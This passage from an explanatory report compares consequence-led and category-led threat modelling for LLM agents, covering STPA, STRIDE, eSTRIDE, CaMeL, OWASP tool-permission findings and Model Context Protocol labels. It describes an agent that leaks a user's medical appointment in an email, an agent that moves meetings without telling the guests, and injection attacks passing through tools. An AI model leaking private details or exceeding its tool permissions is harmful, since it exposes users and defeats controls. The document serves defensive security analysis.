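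**Mistakes with no attacker.** *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that resolves calendar clashes. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting. The assistant moves the meeting and accidentally mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues. No outsider wrote any of the text, so a trace that starts from untrusted inputs wouldn't find this leak. But a rule in code that keeps private event details out of emails to other people would prevent the leak, whether the cause was a mistake or an attack.

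Doshi and colleagues use System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering that also starts from harm but doesn't require an attacker. They list what each affected person values, turn each value into a possible loss, and look for behaviour that could cause that loss. This also covers harm from things the agent fails to do. For example, if the agent moves a meeting without telling the guests, they may miss it, and taking away the agent's tools wouldn't help. Doshi and colleagues propose that software outside the agent require an email to every guest after each change.

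### What the method costs

Nobody seems to have measured how long the consequence-led method takes. The work grows with the number of inputs and tools, and the analyst has to repeat parts of it when either changes. A checklist is easier to divide among people who know only their own part of a system. Agents with a shell or a browser can take too many actions to list, so the analyst has to trace their accounts and network access instead.

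The resulting controls also make agents less useful. The shop's restricted agent can't help customers who can't log in, and even the strongest models completed a smaller share of tasks with CaMeL. Doshi and colleagues accept less autonomy in return for guarantees, and recommend agents built for one task because precise safety requirements are hard to write for a general-purpose agent. If an agent can cause only small, reversible losses, the restrictions may do more harm than the attacks would.

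The method also depends on an accurate list of tools and permissions. OWASP describes plugins that developers tried and replaced but left available to the agent. It also describes tools that only need to read a database but log in with an account that can also delete records. An analyst who relied on the design documents would miss both. It is safer to get the tool list from the running agent and the permissions from the systems it logs in to.

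Tools from other companies are harder to check. Doshi and colleagues propose replacing the Model Context Protocol's optional labels with compulsory ones covering what each tool can do, whether its data are confidential, and whether its outputs are trustworthy. A company can probably rely on such labels for its own tools, but it would need a way to verify the labels on other companies' tools.

### Evidence from direct comparisons

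No published experiment appears to compare the consequence-led method with a category-led one on the same AI agent. The nearest is a car-industry study, *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019), which compared ordinary STRIDE with eSTRIDE, in which analysts first decide which assets matter most and then look for threats to them. Two teams of industry experts had six hours to analyse an app that updates a vehicle's software.

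| | STRIDE | eSTRIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Threats reported | 27 | 13 |
| Correct threats | 12 | 13 |
| High priority | 4 | 8 |
| Medium priority | 2 | 1 |
| Low priority | 6 | 4 |
| Correct threats per hour | 3 | 2.6 |

The other 15 threats that the STRIDE team reported lacked enough detail to judge. The eSTRIDE team found all four of the STRIDE team's high-priority threats and four more, and it discussed in more detail how the attacks would work. The STRIDE team found more of the less serious threats and finished about an hour early.

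This weakly supports starting from what matters most. The study had only seven participants, the eSTRIDE team had an extra member, and the researchers thought team dynamics might explain some of the differences in how the teams worked. The app also had no language model, and eSTRIDE still uses STRIDE's categories once the analysts have chosen the assets. Even the evidence on ordinary STRIDE is thin. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated an earlier comparison of the per-element and per-interaction variants because past experiments had left practitioners with little basis for choosing a technique.

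*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) compares two threat-modelling tools on deliberately insecure applications, so that researchers can check the results against real flaws. Researchers could compare methods for agents in the same way, by building an agent with known flaws and giving it to several teams, each using a different method. The flaws would have to include some that involve an injection passing through several tools and some that involve no injection, so that the selection doesn't favour one method.
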